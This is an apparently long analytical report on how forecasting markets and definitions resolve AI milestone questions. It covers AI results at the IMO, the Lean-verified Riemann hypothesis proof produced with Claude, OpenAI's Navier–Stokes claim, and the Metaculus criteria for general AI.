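Yudkowsky's version was looser about dates, since he had referred to the "technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano wrote that he would have said 10% if models could have attempted the 2025 problems until the end of the year. The difference could have caused a dispute over a gold announced in December, but both companies announced theirs in July.

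The market stood at 45% on July 12. After OpenAI's announcement it jumped to 93%, and a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reports that it resolved to Yes "with Paul confirming". (Manifold had cancelled a separate version, which used its sweepstakes currency, the previous December. It explained on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the criteria were "not really good enough" for that purpose. That version's N/A is easy to mistake for the main market's result.)

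Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, which he defined by a formula based on problem numbers and topics. In 2025 that was Problem 6, which neither company's AI solved, so neither result counted. He had said in advance that a gold medal without the hardest problem would change his mind less. Epoch AI reached a similar view afterwards. By one expert's ratings, the five solved problems were unusually easy for an IMO and the sixth was among the hardest since 2000, so the contest was unlikely to reveal a new ability.

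### Traders' objections before the contest

Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* was nearly the same question, but it required "reliable publications" to report the gold within a month of the contest, by August 20, 2025. Traders in this market and the Christiano–Yudkowsky market spent much of their time considering how a company might get an undeserved Yes.

The first worry was contamination. A model might have seen the answers in training, since solutions to IMO problems go online almost at once. A trader on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* imagined a company announcing a gold in December and claiming to have filtered the 2025 problems out of its training data, which no outsider could verify. The one-month deadline was meant to limit this risk. A commenter on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* gave a separate probability,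 30 to 35%, that an AI would win gold without ever having trained on earlier contest problems. That would be a stricter standard than students face, since they practise on old papers for years.

Traders also worried about repeated attempts. If each version of a system has a 5% chance of gold, 20 independent versions have about a 64% chance of at least one gold. A company that marks its own proofs can see which version won before it announces anything. Official marking makes this harder because the company has to choose one set of answers first, but a company with its own expert markers and enough time could still pick the best set before submitting. However, choosing among many candidate proofs may be a legitimate part of how a system works, so Christiano accepted any automated selection within the time limit.

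The third objection was that staff could adjust a system after seeing the problems. The IMO Grand Challenge, an earlier proposal by AI researchers that inspired several of these markets, would have prevented this by requiring the developer to release the system as open source before the first day. One trader wrote that without such a condition, "we'd just be taking the AI developer's word for it."

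The market's creator, who goes by jack, conceded that cheating was possible. But he definitely wanted to count announcements like DeepMind's 2024 silver-medal result, had that system met the time limit, and he had not seen or thought of any verification requirement that would accept them and still prevent cheating. Most leading models are closed, so requiring an open model would exclude nearly everyone likely to succeed.

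Jack's rule worked well in 2025. It would have accepted DeepMind's result, which almost nobody disputes, while an open-source condition would have rejected it. But the resolver still depends on the company for the time limit and the number of attempts, however many newspapers report the score. According to GDN Online, OpenAI's Brown told reporters that the model had run many lines of reasoning in parallel, and he would say only that the cost was "very expensive".

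### The same scores under seven rules

The table applies seven rules to the two announcements. Answers marked "On its wording" follow from the text of the rule and are not recorded resolutions.

| Question or definition | What it required | Answer after the 2025 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, Christiano–Yudkowsky | Acknowledgement by either man | Yes |
| Manifold, IMO 2025 | A report in "reliable publications" by August 20 | Yes, on its wording |
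| Manifold, public models | A model that outsiders could use before the contest | No |
| Polymarket, 2025 | A win shown by the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize | No, on its wording |
| Metaculus, open-source AI | A gold medal for an open-source AI | Still open |
| AI Forecasting Dictionary | A credible media report | Yes for DeepMind, doubtful for OpenAI |
| AI Forecasting Dictionary | A credible technical announcement | Yes for both |

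Metaculus' baseline formula shows how much the choice of resolution rule could change a forecaster's score. If the question resolved Yes, Christiano's 8% would have scored −264 and Yudkowsky's 16% would have scored −164. If it resolved No, they would have scored +88 and +75. Based on the same ten proofs, Yudkowsky scores higher under the rule the two men chose, which gives a Yes, and Christiano scores higher under Polymarket's, which gives a No.

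Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved to No on July 29. Its creator, Lovre, relied on MathArena, a project that had tested publicly available models on the new problems and found none close to gold.

A trader objected that a new paper had got better results from an older public model. Lovre replied that the paper had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. He argued that people who know the answers can nudge a model towards them, in the extreme case by pasting in the solutions and asking for them back. DeepMind had also given its model hints but described them as general. Lovre said that if the same models reached gold or near it in 2026 with the exact same prompts, he would refund Yes bettors twice what they would have won.

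Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) is older than the Christiano–Yudkowsky forecasts. The July results didn't resolve the question because neither company had released its model. Forecasters' estimate afterwards was August 15, 2026.

### Reuters and the Dictionary's two definitions

Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) is a mixed case under the Dictionary's definition of a credible media report. In the full headline, Reuters attested to Google's gold ("clinches") but only relayed OpenAI's claim ("also claims win"). The opening sentence treated the companies alike, reporting that both "said" their models had won. In the next sentence, Reuters stated in its own voice that AI systems had crossed the gold-medal threshold for the first time.

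A strict resolver could accept the article for DeepMind, since the IMO's president had confirmed the score. For OpenAI, the sentence Reuters wrote without attribution arguably meets the definition, but the headline suggests otherwise and the claim still relied on the company's graders. The Manifold market's phrase "reported by reliable publications" avoids the problem, because a newspaper that relays a claim has still reported it.

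The press was also imprecise about the score. New Scientist's headline was *AIs score top marks in mathematics* (Wilkins, 2025), but the AIs scored 35 out of 42, and five students scored 42. A resolver who relied on the headline could have wrongly settled a question about a perfect score. The article did note that some mathematicians were cautious because the companies had disclosed so little.

Both results qualify as credible technical announcements. DeepMind's researchers signed a blog post and linked to the proofs. OpenAI's case is less straightforward because Wei announced the result on X, but Epoch AI's article discussed the problems one by one and quoted from the proofs, so it qualifies as a second-hand report from a trusted technical source. None of these documents establishes that the models kept to the time limit, but the Dictionary's definitions don't require them to.

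### Why Polymarket's sources stayed silent

Under the rules of Polymarket's market, which Struct reproduces, the market first appears to resolve to Yes if "any AI gets a gold medal" at the Olympiad by December 31, 2025. The rules then name two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, and the market resolves to Yes if either "demonstrates that an AI has won the challenge/prize". The market had 929 traders and a volume of about $1 million. Shares of No last traded at 99.9 cents, five months after two companies reported gold-level scores.

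Neither source had recorded a win, and neither was likely to. The proposal on the *IMO Grand Challenge* page gives the AI each problem in Lean and requires a Lean proof that a computer can check within ten minutes, but OpenAI and DeepMind had worked in ordinary language. In a Lean community (2025) discussion on July 21, Eric Wieser doubted that anyone was claiming to have met the challenge's presumed conditions, especially the open-source one. Another participant pointed out that nobody had officially established the formal rules, so the source Polymarket had named might have had no way to declare a winner.

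The trading firm XTX Markets set up the AIMO Prize, which offers $5 million to the first AI to reach gold standard in a contest the prize has approved. Unlike in the Grand Challenge, the AI must read the problems as the students do and write solutions that people can read. But IMO coordinators marked DeepMind's solutions and OpenAI used its own markers, so neither had entered an approved contest. To win money in the prize's 2024 round, teams also had to publish their code, data and model parameters, which a leading lab is unlikely to do with its best system.

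Some forecasters had read the resolution rules closely. When the IMO 2025 market on Manifold was at about 70%, a trader there noticed that real-money markets were near 30%, and another guessed that those markets required an open-source AI. Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) was directly about the AIMO Prize, and in mid-2025 its forecasters gave only a 17% chance that the prize would be won that year.

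Holders of Yes shares had a reasonable complaint, since the first sentence of the rules seems to describe what happened in July. But read literally, even that sentence favours No, because only people under 20 can enter the IMO, so no AI "gets" a medal, whatever its score. In 2021 Yudkowsky had called the open-source requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could stop people from judging the claim true when the capability existed, and Polymarket traders who held Yes shares lost money because of roughly that obstacle.

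### Perfect scores in 2026

The following July, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), said their models had scored 42 out of 42 at the Olympiad in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reported that only seven of the 666 students had done the same. In *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, Chen (2026) stated RedNote's score as a fact rather than as the company's claim, and didn't mention Huawei.

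The IMO's organisers marked both models' answers. The conditions were also somewhat tighter than those the labs had described in 2025. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit within a set time, which limited how long they could spend choosing among attempts or adjusting their systems. They were not allowed to intervene while the model worked, but the assurance that no human helped still came from the companies themselves.

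Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported four more perfect scores from his own tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. *Premieră mondială* (2026), in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, explains that AI agents based on Claude did the grading, and that much of the press treated all six results as equivalent. Anthropic makes Claude, so it made both the model behind the grading and one of the models being graded. The scores may well be right, but a forecasting question that requires official grading can count only two of the six.

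An automatic summary above the AFP story would have further misled a hurried resolver. It placed the results at the 2024 Olympiad and said that "experts" had confirmed the AI systems' progress, although Das was the only outside tester in the article.

The 2026 results also bear on Metaculus' open-source question. RedNote promised to release its model "in the near future". In *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), Cline, a company that makes AI coding tools, reported that a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek scored above that year's gold cutoff of 29 points. Cline disguised which model had written each proof, but it chose the markers and the setup. Resolving the question on this evidence would require deciding whether a gold-level score on a private test counts as a gold medal, and whether a model qualifies if its developer makes it open-source only after the contest.

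Sponsorship could bias official marking. The IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners* describes OpenAI as a Diamond sponsor of the IMO Association. This is no reason to doubt the marks given to Huawei or RedNote, and published proofs limit how far a marker could favour anyone. Still, anyone writing a question that depends on the IMO's word about an OpenAI model should take the sponsorship into account.

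Polymarket had opened a new market for 2026 with the same two sources. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows Yes shares trading at 82 cents in June, before the contest. In August, AI's perfect scores were public and better than its results the year before, but Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* gave Yes a chance of between 15% and 22%.

The price was probably low because traders had expected the market to settle once the scores came out, and looked harder at the named sources when it didn't. A commentary on the market's page instead attributes the low price to no AI having formally entered a contest reserved for young people, but this was equally true in June. In any case, the price is weak evidence of what people believed, since total trading was only $10,014 and a few small bets could move it.

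A market meant to follow the scores could have resolved to Yes if the IMO, or a credible media report citing it, confirmed that the coordinators who mark the papers had given an AI's solutions at least that year's gold cutoff. DeepMind's result would have met that rule on July 21, 2025, when Dolinar confirmed the 35 points, but OpenAI's would not have, although its proofs earned the same score.

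## Machine-checked proofs and the Riemann hypothesis

Resolving a forecasting question about a mathematical proof doesn't have to depend on who judges the proof. In *formal verification*, someone writes every step of the proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer program checks that each step follows logically. In November 2026, this method confirmed within about a day that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was correct, but it couldn't establish how much of the proof was an AI's work.

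### How Lean checks a proof

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even integers is even, the writer must first define an integer n as even if n = 2k for some integer k. The theorem then states that if a and b are even, a + b is too. The writer proves it by taking integers k and m with a = 2k and b = 2m, and showing that a + b = 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). Lean breaks this argument into very small steps, and a fairly short program called the *kernel* checks each one against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

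A proof can pass Lean's check no matter who wrote the steps or whether anyone understands them. Until recently, though, people usually understood a proof before they put it into Lean. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes volunteers who formalised the prime number theorem from a "blueprint", a map of every statement in the proof and how the statements depend on one another. Proofs in Lean also build on Mathlib, a public library of definitions and theorems.

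### What the computer leaves to people

A valid proof of the wrong statement does not establish the intended result. If the definition of "even" accidentally covered all integers, Lean would accept a proof that 3 is even, and every step would be correct. Someone has to read the formal statement and confirm that it means what mathematicians intend. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls this the crucial bit of verification that humans must still do.

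For the Riemann hypothesis the statement is short. The zeta function ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is a complex number with real part above 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to every other complex number except 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured where the function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathlib's version amounts to this:

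The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives ζ(1) a placeholder value, which the condition s ≠ 1 excludes. A reader has to confirm that details like this are harmless. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) presented a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

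A Lean file can also assume the result it is supposed to prove. The writer can declare any statement an *axiom*, which the kernel accepts without proof. This is easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem. Ordinary proofs need at most three standard axioms: a version of the axiom of choice and two technical rules about when statements or objects count as equal. Any other axiom needs an explanation.

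### Seventeen million lines

Levent Alpöge, who had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, is a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), citing AP, reports that he made the discovery late on November 15. He then asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce it, since the company was about to go public. On November 20 he posted a four-page note on his website and released the proof as a Lean library, but did not publish an ordinary paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the library's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

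The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement certifying "both the statement and the proof". Two organisations that support this work, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed the joint statement. Mint counts them as two separate groups, but a joint statement is one report, and the independence came mainly from the software.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. He compiled every file without an error, then ran checkers that other programmers had written independently of Lean's kernel. Nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in a little over three. Lean4lean accepted every file after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps that five files had hit. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) also reports that the five main theorems rely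 only on the three standard axioms, and that two comparison tools confirmed the statement hadn't been replaced with an easier one. Sutherland also tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with them. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a few slow checks, including a run of the full export through Lean's own kernel, were still running on November 22.

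Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. That covers the steps, but every checker also tests the same statement. Suppose each checker has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of accepting a false proof, and there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the formal statement is wrong. The chance of a misleading result is then roughly

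one checker: 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.11%

three checkers: 0.001³ + 0.0001 ≈ 0.01%

These figures are invented, and they are surely too pessimistic for the Riemann hypothesis. But extra checkers soon stop helping, so a resolver with 15 minutes should use that time to find out who compared the proof's statement of the hypothesis with Mathlib's.

### A poor fit with the Dictionary

Alpöge's release immediately met the AI Forecasting Dictionary's definition of a credible technical announcement. He wrote the post himself, and the library is clearly a sample output. However, the definition doesn't require anybody to run the files, so the seventeen million lines would have qualified even if they had failed to compile. Nobody could have spotted that problem by skimming them.

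Suppose instead that someone had uploaded the same library anonymously, without a post or preprint. Once several checkers had accepted it, nobody could seriously have doubted the hypothesis, but the upload would not have met the definition until a trusted source wrote about it. A researcher's name matters when readers have to take a result on trust, but they can check a Lean proof without trusting its author.

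The definition of a credible media report fits no better, because a newspaper that attests to the proof is usually relaying the result of the computer check. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* stated without attribution that the hypothesis "was caught" after a 167-year hunt. Other outlets still called the proof a claim in December, including TRT Haber in *Clay Matematik Enstitüsü, 167 yıllık matematik probleminin yapay zekayla çözüldüğü iddiasını araştırıyor*. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* said that Alpöge "claims to have solved it" and treated verification of his work as still to come.

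Both articles drew on the BBC's interview with Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem. So did International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which reported that any award must wait until "formal verification is complete". "Formal" here presumably refers to the institute's official procedure. In Lean, it refers to the language a proof is written in, and the communities had already certified this proof. A resolver who treated these articles as separate reasons for doubt would count one interview about prize money several times.

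The Week also reported that the proof was 250,000 pages long. According to International Business Times, Alpöge apologised for a joke about that figure.

### When each rule is met

The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and the Riemann hypothesis is one of them. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets three conditions before the institute will consider a solution:

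- A "qualifying outlet" must have published it. This normally means a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute.
- At least two years must have passed since publication.
- The world's mathematicians must generally accept it. The institute judges this at its own discretion, from evidence such as independent papers, conferences and awards.

If it then thinks the solution merits detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area. It doesn't accept direct submissions or supplementary material from authors, so Alpöge can't speed up the process by sending his files.

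The institute can relax its conditions on where a solution is published if experts advise that the published solution is likely to be correct, and a Lean certificate would be a good basis for that advice. The rules contain no similar exception to the two-year wait, although the institute may change them.

| Evidence rule | Date met | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Credible technical announcement | November 20, 2026 | Alpöge's note and Lean library |
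| Formal certification | November 21, 2026 | Joint statement of the Lean and Mathlib communities |
| Credible media report | Late November 2026 | Hindustan Times attests to the proof |
| Peer-reviewed publication | Not met by early December 2026 | No journal has published a full readable account |
| Clay's qualifying publication | Not met by early December 2026 | As above |
| Clay's two-year wait | December 2028 at the earliest | Assumes that a journal publishes the proof at once |
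| Clay's general acceptance | Undecided | The institute's own judgement |

December 2028 is optimistic, given how slowly mathematics journals review even papers of ordinary length. The only Millennium Prize awarded so far also took years. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced his award in 2010.

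The institute's website would have misled anyone looking for a quick answer, because it still listed the Riemann hypothesis as "Unsolved" on November 22 and as "Active" by the next day. MathWorld lists the institute's status and the mathematical status in separate columns, and the mathematical status is "solved".

### The forecasts and their rules

Most forecasters had expected a much longer wait. In July 2025, Metaculus' forecast for resolving the hypothesis was April 2044, as shown beside casens' *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021). Just before the announcement, the forecast was about 2035, according to the AI newsletter thezvi, which notes that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date. The same newsletter quotes Terence Tao suggesting "maybe 2050" 35 days before the proof. Matt Schwartz won $200 on an even-odds bet with the mathematician Daniel Litt, made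 in December 2024, that a proof would exist by the end of 2026.

That bet was only about whether a proof would exist, while most of the questions below have further requirements. Their answers as of early December 2026 are based on the wording of the rules, not on recorded resolutions.

| Question | What it requires | Earlier forecast | Answer on its wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, OpenAI first | OpenAI makes the first valid proof public before 2027 | 3% (April 2026) | No |
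| Manifold, human or AI | Peer review and a prestigious journal | 20% collaboration, 3% AI, 75% no proof (February 2026) | Still open |
| Manifold, 129 conjectures | Acceptance by most mathematicians, and over 90% of the work by AI | 13% before 2027 (December 2025) | Doubtful on the Riemann proof alone |
| Metaculus, independent AI | An AI "operating independently" and a peer-reviewed journal | Median of June 2035 (November 2025) | Still open |
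| Kalshi, Millennium Prize | An official award by the Clay Mathematics Institute | 3% before 2027 (June 2026) | Still open |

Manifold's market *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* has the clearest rule. The date of public release decides which proof came first, and the market resolves to No if another party's valid proof comes before OpenAI's. Alpöge's release is enough to settle it, without a journal or a prize committee.

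If a proof exists but no journal publishes it in time, traders on Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* could argue about whether the deadline applies to producing a verified proof or to publishing it. The market may then resolve to N/A, as though there were no proof, long after mathematicians have started using the result.

In June 2026, the Kalshi market listed in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* gave a 13% chance of an award before 2028. Because the prize requires a two-year wait after publication, the solution would have had to be in a qualifying outlet before 2026, and no such publication was known. Unless traders expected the institute to change its rules, they overlooked the waiting period, and 13% was far too high.

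Polymarket's market on the Millennium Prize Problems for 2025, whose rules Struct reproduces, was a little looser. It would have resolved Yes if the institute had announced a prize, "or otherwise that any one of these problems has been solved", which could have happened years before any payment. None of these rules mentions a Lean certificate, although that was the evidence that convinced mathematicians in November.

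### Did an AI prove it?

The Lean files are only indirect evidence of who did what. Understanding AI estimates that they contain more Lean code than people have ever written. Alpöge's timeline begins on October 6, and if the whole library dates from the 45 days before its release, it grew by about 386,000 lines a day. Software must have written nearly all of it. But line count is a poor measure of who contributed the ideas. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reported that one team compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines, so more than 99% of the original text was apparently dispensable.

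The main evidence about the ideas is Alpöge's note, which thezvi quotes at length. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided the work to the right analogous setting for the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. One of Claude's suggestions was how many times to repeat a certain construction, an answer Alpöge expected to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He also admitted that he hadn't mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

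He works for the company that sells Claude, and he was writing in the week of its stock market debut, so a resolver should consider whether he overstated the model's share. He also had a reason to understate it, since he could receive the prize and Claude presumably can't, because the rules refer to a "person". The model was an internal version, so outsiders can't repeat the work. Full transcripts would be much better evidence than anyone's recollection.

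His account settles some questions. "Did AI make a substantial contribution?" is a clear Yes. "Did an AI operating independently prove the hypothesis?" should be No, because even an Anthropic employee with a reason to praise the model describes steering it. Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* falls in between. It counts a collaboration only if the AI did "an overwhelming amount of the work (>90%)". If one sentence from Alpöge pointed the project in the right direction, that sentence could be 1% of the effort but half of the insight. The market may avoid this problem because its list also includes the Jacobian conjecture.

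OpenAI may also deserve a small share of the credit for the result. Alpöge's timeline starts with an OpenAI announcement made the same day the company reported a model's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a stepping stone to the full hypothesis. Anyone writing a forecasting question about which company's AI solved the problem would have to specify whether such earlier results count.

Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, had shared an unfinished proof of more than 900 pages with colleagues months earlier. It became public hours after Alpöge's. If he repairs the gaps, there will also be a human proof, but a rule based on the first valid public proof will still favour Alpöge.

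Internet access can make it even harder to tell who wrote a proof. Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, a market for 2025, let the AI browse freely. A trader pointed out that the AI could then copy a human's proof, so the market effectively depended on whether anyone would prove the hypothesis. The same problem was behind the Erdős claims of October 2025. Lean can't detect copying, because a copied proof passes every check.

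A forecasting question about authorship needs its own test. The test could require that no person suggested a mathematical idea after the first prompt, that the developer published the transcripts, and that an outside mathematician read them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would fail the first condition.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Ten weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to another Millennium Prize Problem, which was received differently. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, reported that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The release included a readable proof and a formal version in Lean. An internal model found the argument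 in about 88 hours, using around 10,000 agents in the successful group, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

At first the Lean check was persuasive here too. Scientific American wrote in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the check "all but guarantees" correctness, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine he was thrilled. Three days later the Clay Mathematics Institute described the problem as "apparently" settled. But on November 23 MathWorld still called OpenAI's work a "proposed solution", while it described the Riemann hypothesis as "solved". In December Globes, citing the BBC, reported that researchers had less confidence in OpenAI's work than in Alpöge's proof.

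Much of the dispute was about credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working with Alpöge on the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. He alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI acknowledged that a rumour had prompted its effort, but denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's unpublished work. It couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Both teams relied heavily on methods by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and the institute's rules let it include people who did such earlier work in an award.

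Borrowing an idea doesn't make a proof invalid, so a resolver deciding whether the problem was solved can ignore this dispute. The quality of the verification is relevant, and MathWorld cites the Lean and Mathlib communities' independent check for the Riemann hypothesis, but only OpenAI's announcement and the institute's cautious response for Navier–Stokes. The formal statement for Navier–Stokes probably also takes more work to confirm, since the official problem has four versions, with conditions on the fluid, the force and the energy.

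The Navier–Stokes result is the stronger candidate for a Yes on authorship. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, assigned its versions to different groups of agents, and used another AI tool to pass useful insights between groups. By OpenAI's account, no mathematician guided the argument as Alpöge had guided Claude. The Navier–Stokes result also came first, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is more widely accepted. The resolution of isinlor's Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), which stood at 38% in November 2025, could therefore depend on which problem a resolver considers the next one.

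Kalshi's rule might exclude OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result even if the institute eventually awards a prize for the problem. The rule requires "a positive proof as originally stated, not a counterexample or disproof", whereas the institute accepts an answer in either direction. OpenAI proved two of the four official statements, but in both the flow breaks down, and OpenAI itself describes that outcome as a disproof.

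## Evidence for the arrival of general AI

No program can check for the existence of general AI the way Lean can check a proof. Two long-running Metaculus questions each replace the vague idea of "general AI" with a list of tests that one system must pass.

The easier question, on the first "weakly general" AI system, opened on January 18, 2020 as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. "Weakly general" came into the title later. Its author, listed as Anthony (2020), is the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded Metaculus. The general AI question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), followed on August 23 with harder tests. Each question has four criteria:

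| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize" | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that can include images and audio |
| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as Winogrande | Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects |
| Reach the 75th percentile of students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015–2020, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
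| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of real-time play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions, when given suitable robotic hardware |

In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In an adversarial Turing test, the judges ask questions designed to expose the machine. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". The system must work out what the pronoun refers to. The SAT is an American university entrance exam.

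Both questions also require a single "unified" system, to rule out a set of specialist programs combined to pass the tests. For the weakly general question, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or name the objects it sees while playing the game.

### What counts as proof

For the weakly general AI question, Metaculus accepts either a direct demonstration of a system meeting the criteria or a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system can meet them. If people contest the evidence, Aguirre and two AI experts he chooses "in good faith" decide by majority vote.

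The general AI question can resolve in three ways, and the earliest one counts. The first is a demonstration that covers all the criteria. The second is a statement by the developers, which works as it does for the weakly general question. The third is a majority vote by a committee formed only to resolve this question, made up of the question's author and two experts he chooses. The vote is enough by itself here, while on the weakly general question it only settles disputes. Read literally, the rule lets the committee declare that general AI exists even if nobody has demonstrated it and no developer claims it.

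Both questions resolve to the date when a talk, press release, paper or other public report first described the system and its capabilities, even if the experts vote months later.

### Forecasts since 2020

The median forecasts have moved a long way, in both directions. The figures below come from The Decoder, Anthony's question page, a copy saved by Longterm Wiki, and a later list of questions on Metaculus.

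| Time of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open |
| About 2022 | October 2042 | – |
| 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| Late October 2025 | – | June 2033 |
| March 20, 2026 | April 11, 2028 | August 2032 |
| About mid-2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |

Both questions were still open in mid-2026. At that time, forecasters gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by September 23, 2026 and a 25% chance that it would arrive after November 1, 2029. For general AI, the corresponding dates were March 26, 2028 and October 2036.

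The forecast date for weakly general AI moved more than two years later between 2023 and March 2026, although AI improved enormously. Forecasters may have realised that the remaining obstacles had little to do with how capable the best models were. A trader on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a Manifold market on the same subject, bet on No because of the *Montezuma's Revenge* and "unified system" requirements. A company can sell a better chatbot without meeting either requirement.

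### One system for all four tests

A careless resolver might go down the list, find a document for each criterion and answer Yes once the list is complete. But the documents have to describe the same system. If T is the date on which a given system meets a given criterion, the question depends on

arrival date = the earliest, over all systems, of (the latest T over the four criteria)

The careless method swaps the two steps. It finds the earliest system to meet each criterion, then takes the latest of those four dates. The result is never later than the correct date and is often earlier. Suppose a game-playing program explores all 24 rooms in 2024 but can't read, and a chatbot passes the other three tests in 2026 but doesn't master the game until 2029. The careless method gives 2026, but the correct date is 2029, when the chatbot first meets all four criteria.

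The same mistake is possible with any forecast that has several parts. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) describes how the yearly *State of AI Report* grades each of its own predictions on every condition, not just the easiest. By that standard, its ten predictions from the previous year included two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

Forecasters also have to multiply the chances of meeting each criterion. If a system had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of the four criteria by some date, it would have a 0.9⁴, or 66%, chance of meeting them all. In practice the chances aren't independent, since a strong model tends to do well on several tests. But one hard criterion can still determine most of the forecast. If the chances were 98% for each of three criteria and 40% for the fourth, the chance of meeting all four would be 38%, again assuming independence.

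The "unified" requirement is easier to satisfy than it looks. A developer could take one language model and train it further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The model would count as unified because it would have no separate game-playing part and could talk about what it was doing, even if the extra training made it worse at everything else. The requirement is also unclear about models that use other programs as tools. If a chatbot writes a small program to play the game, a resolver could reasonably count the chatbot and the program as one system or as two.

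### Tests that nobody runs

The Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest last held in 2019, offered a silver prize to the first program that judges couldn't distinguish from a person in typed conversation. No program ever won it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that winning the silver prize was the hardest of the four criteria, because it was the only one in which people were trying to make the machine fail.

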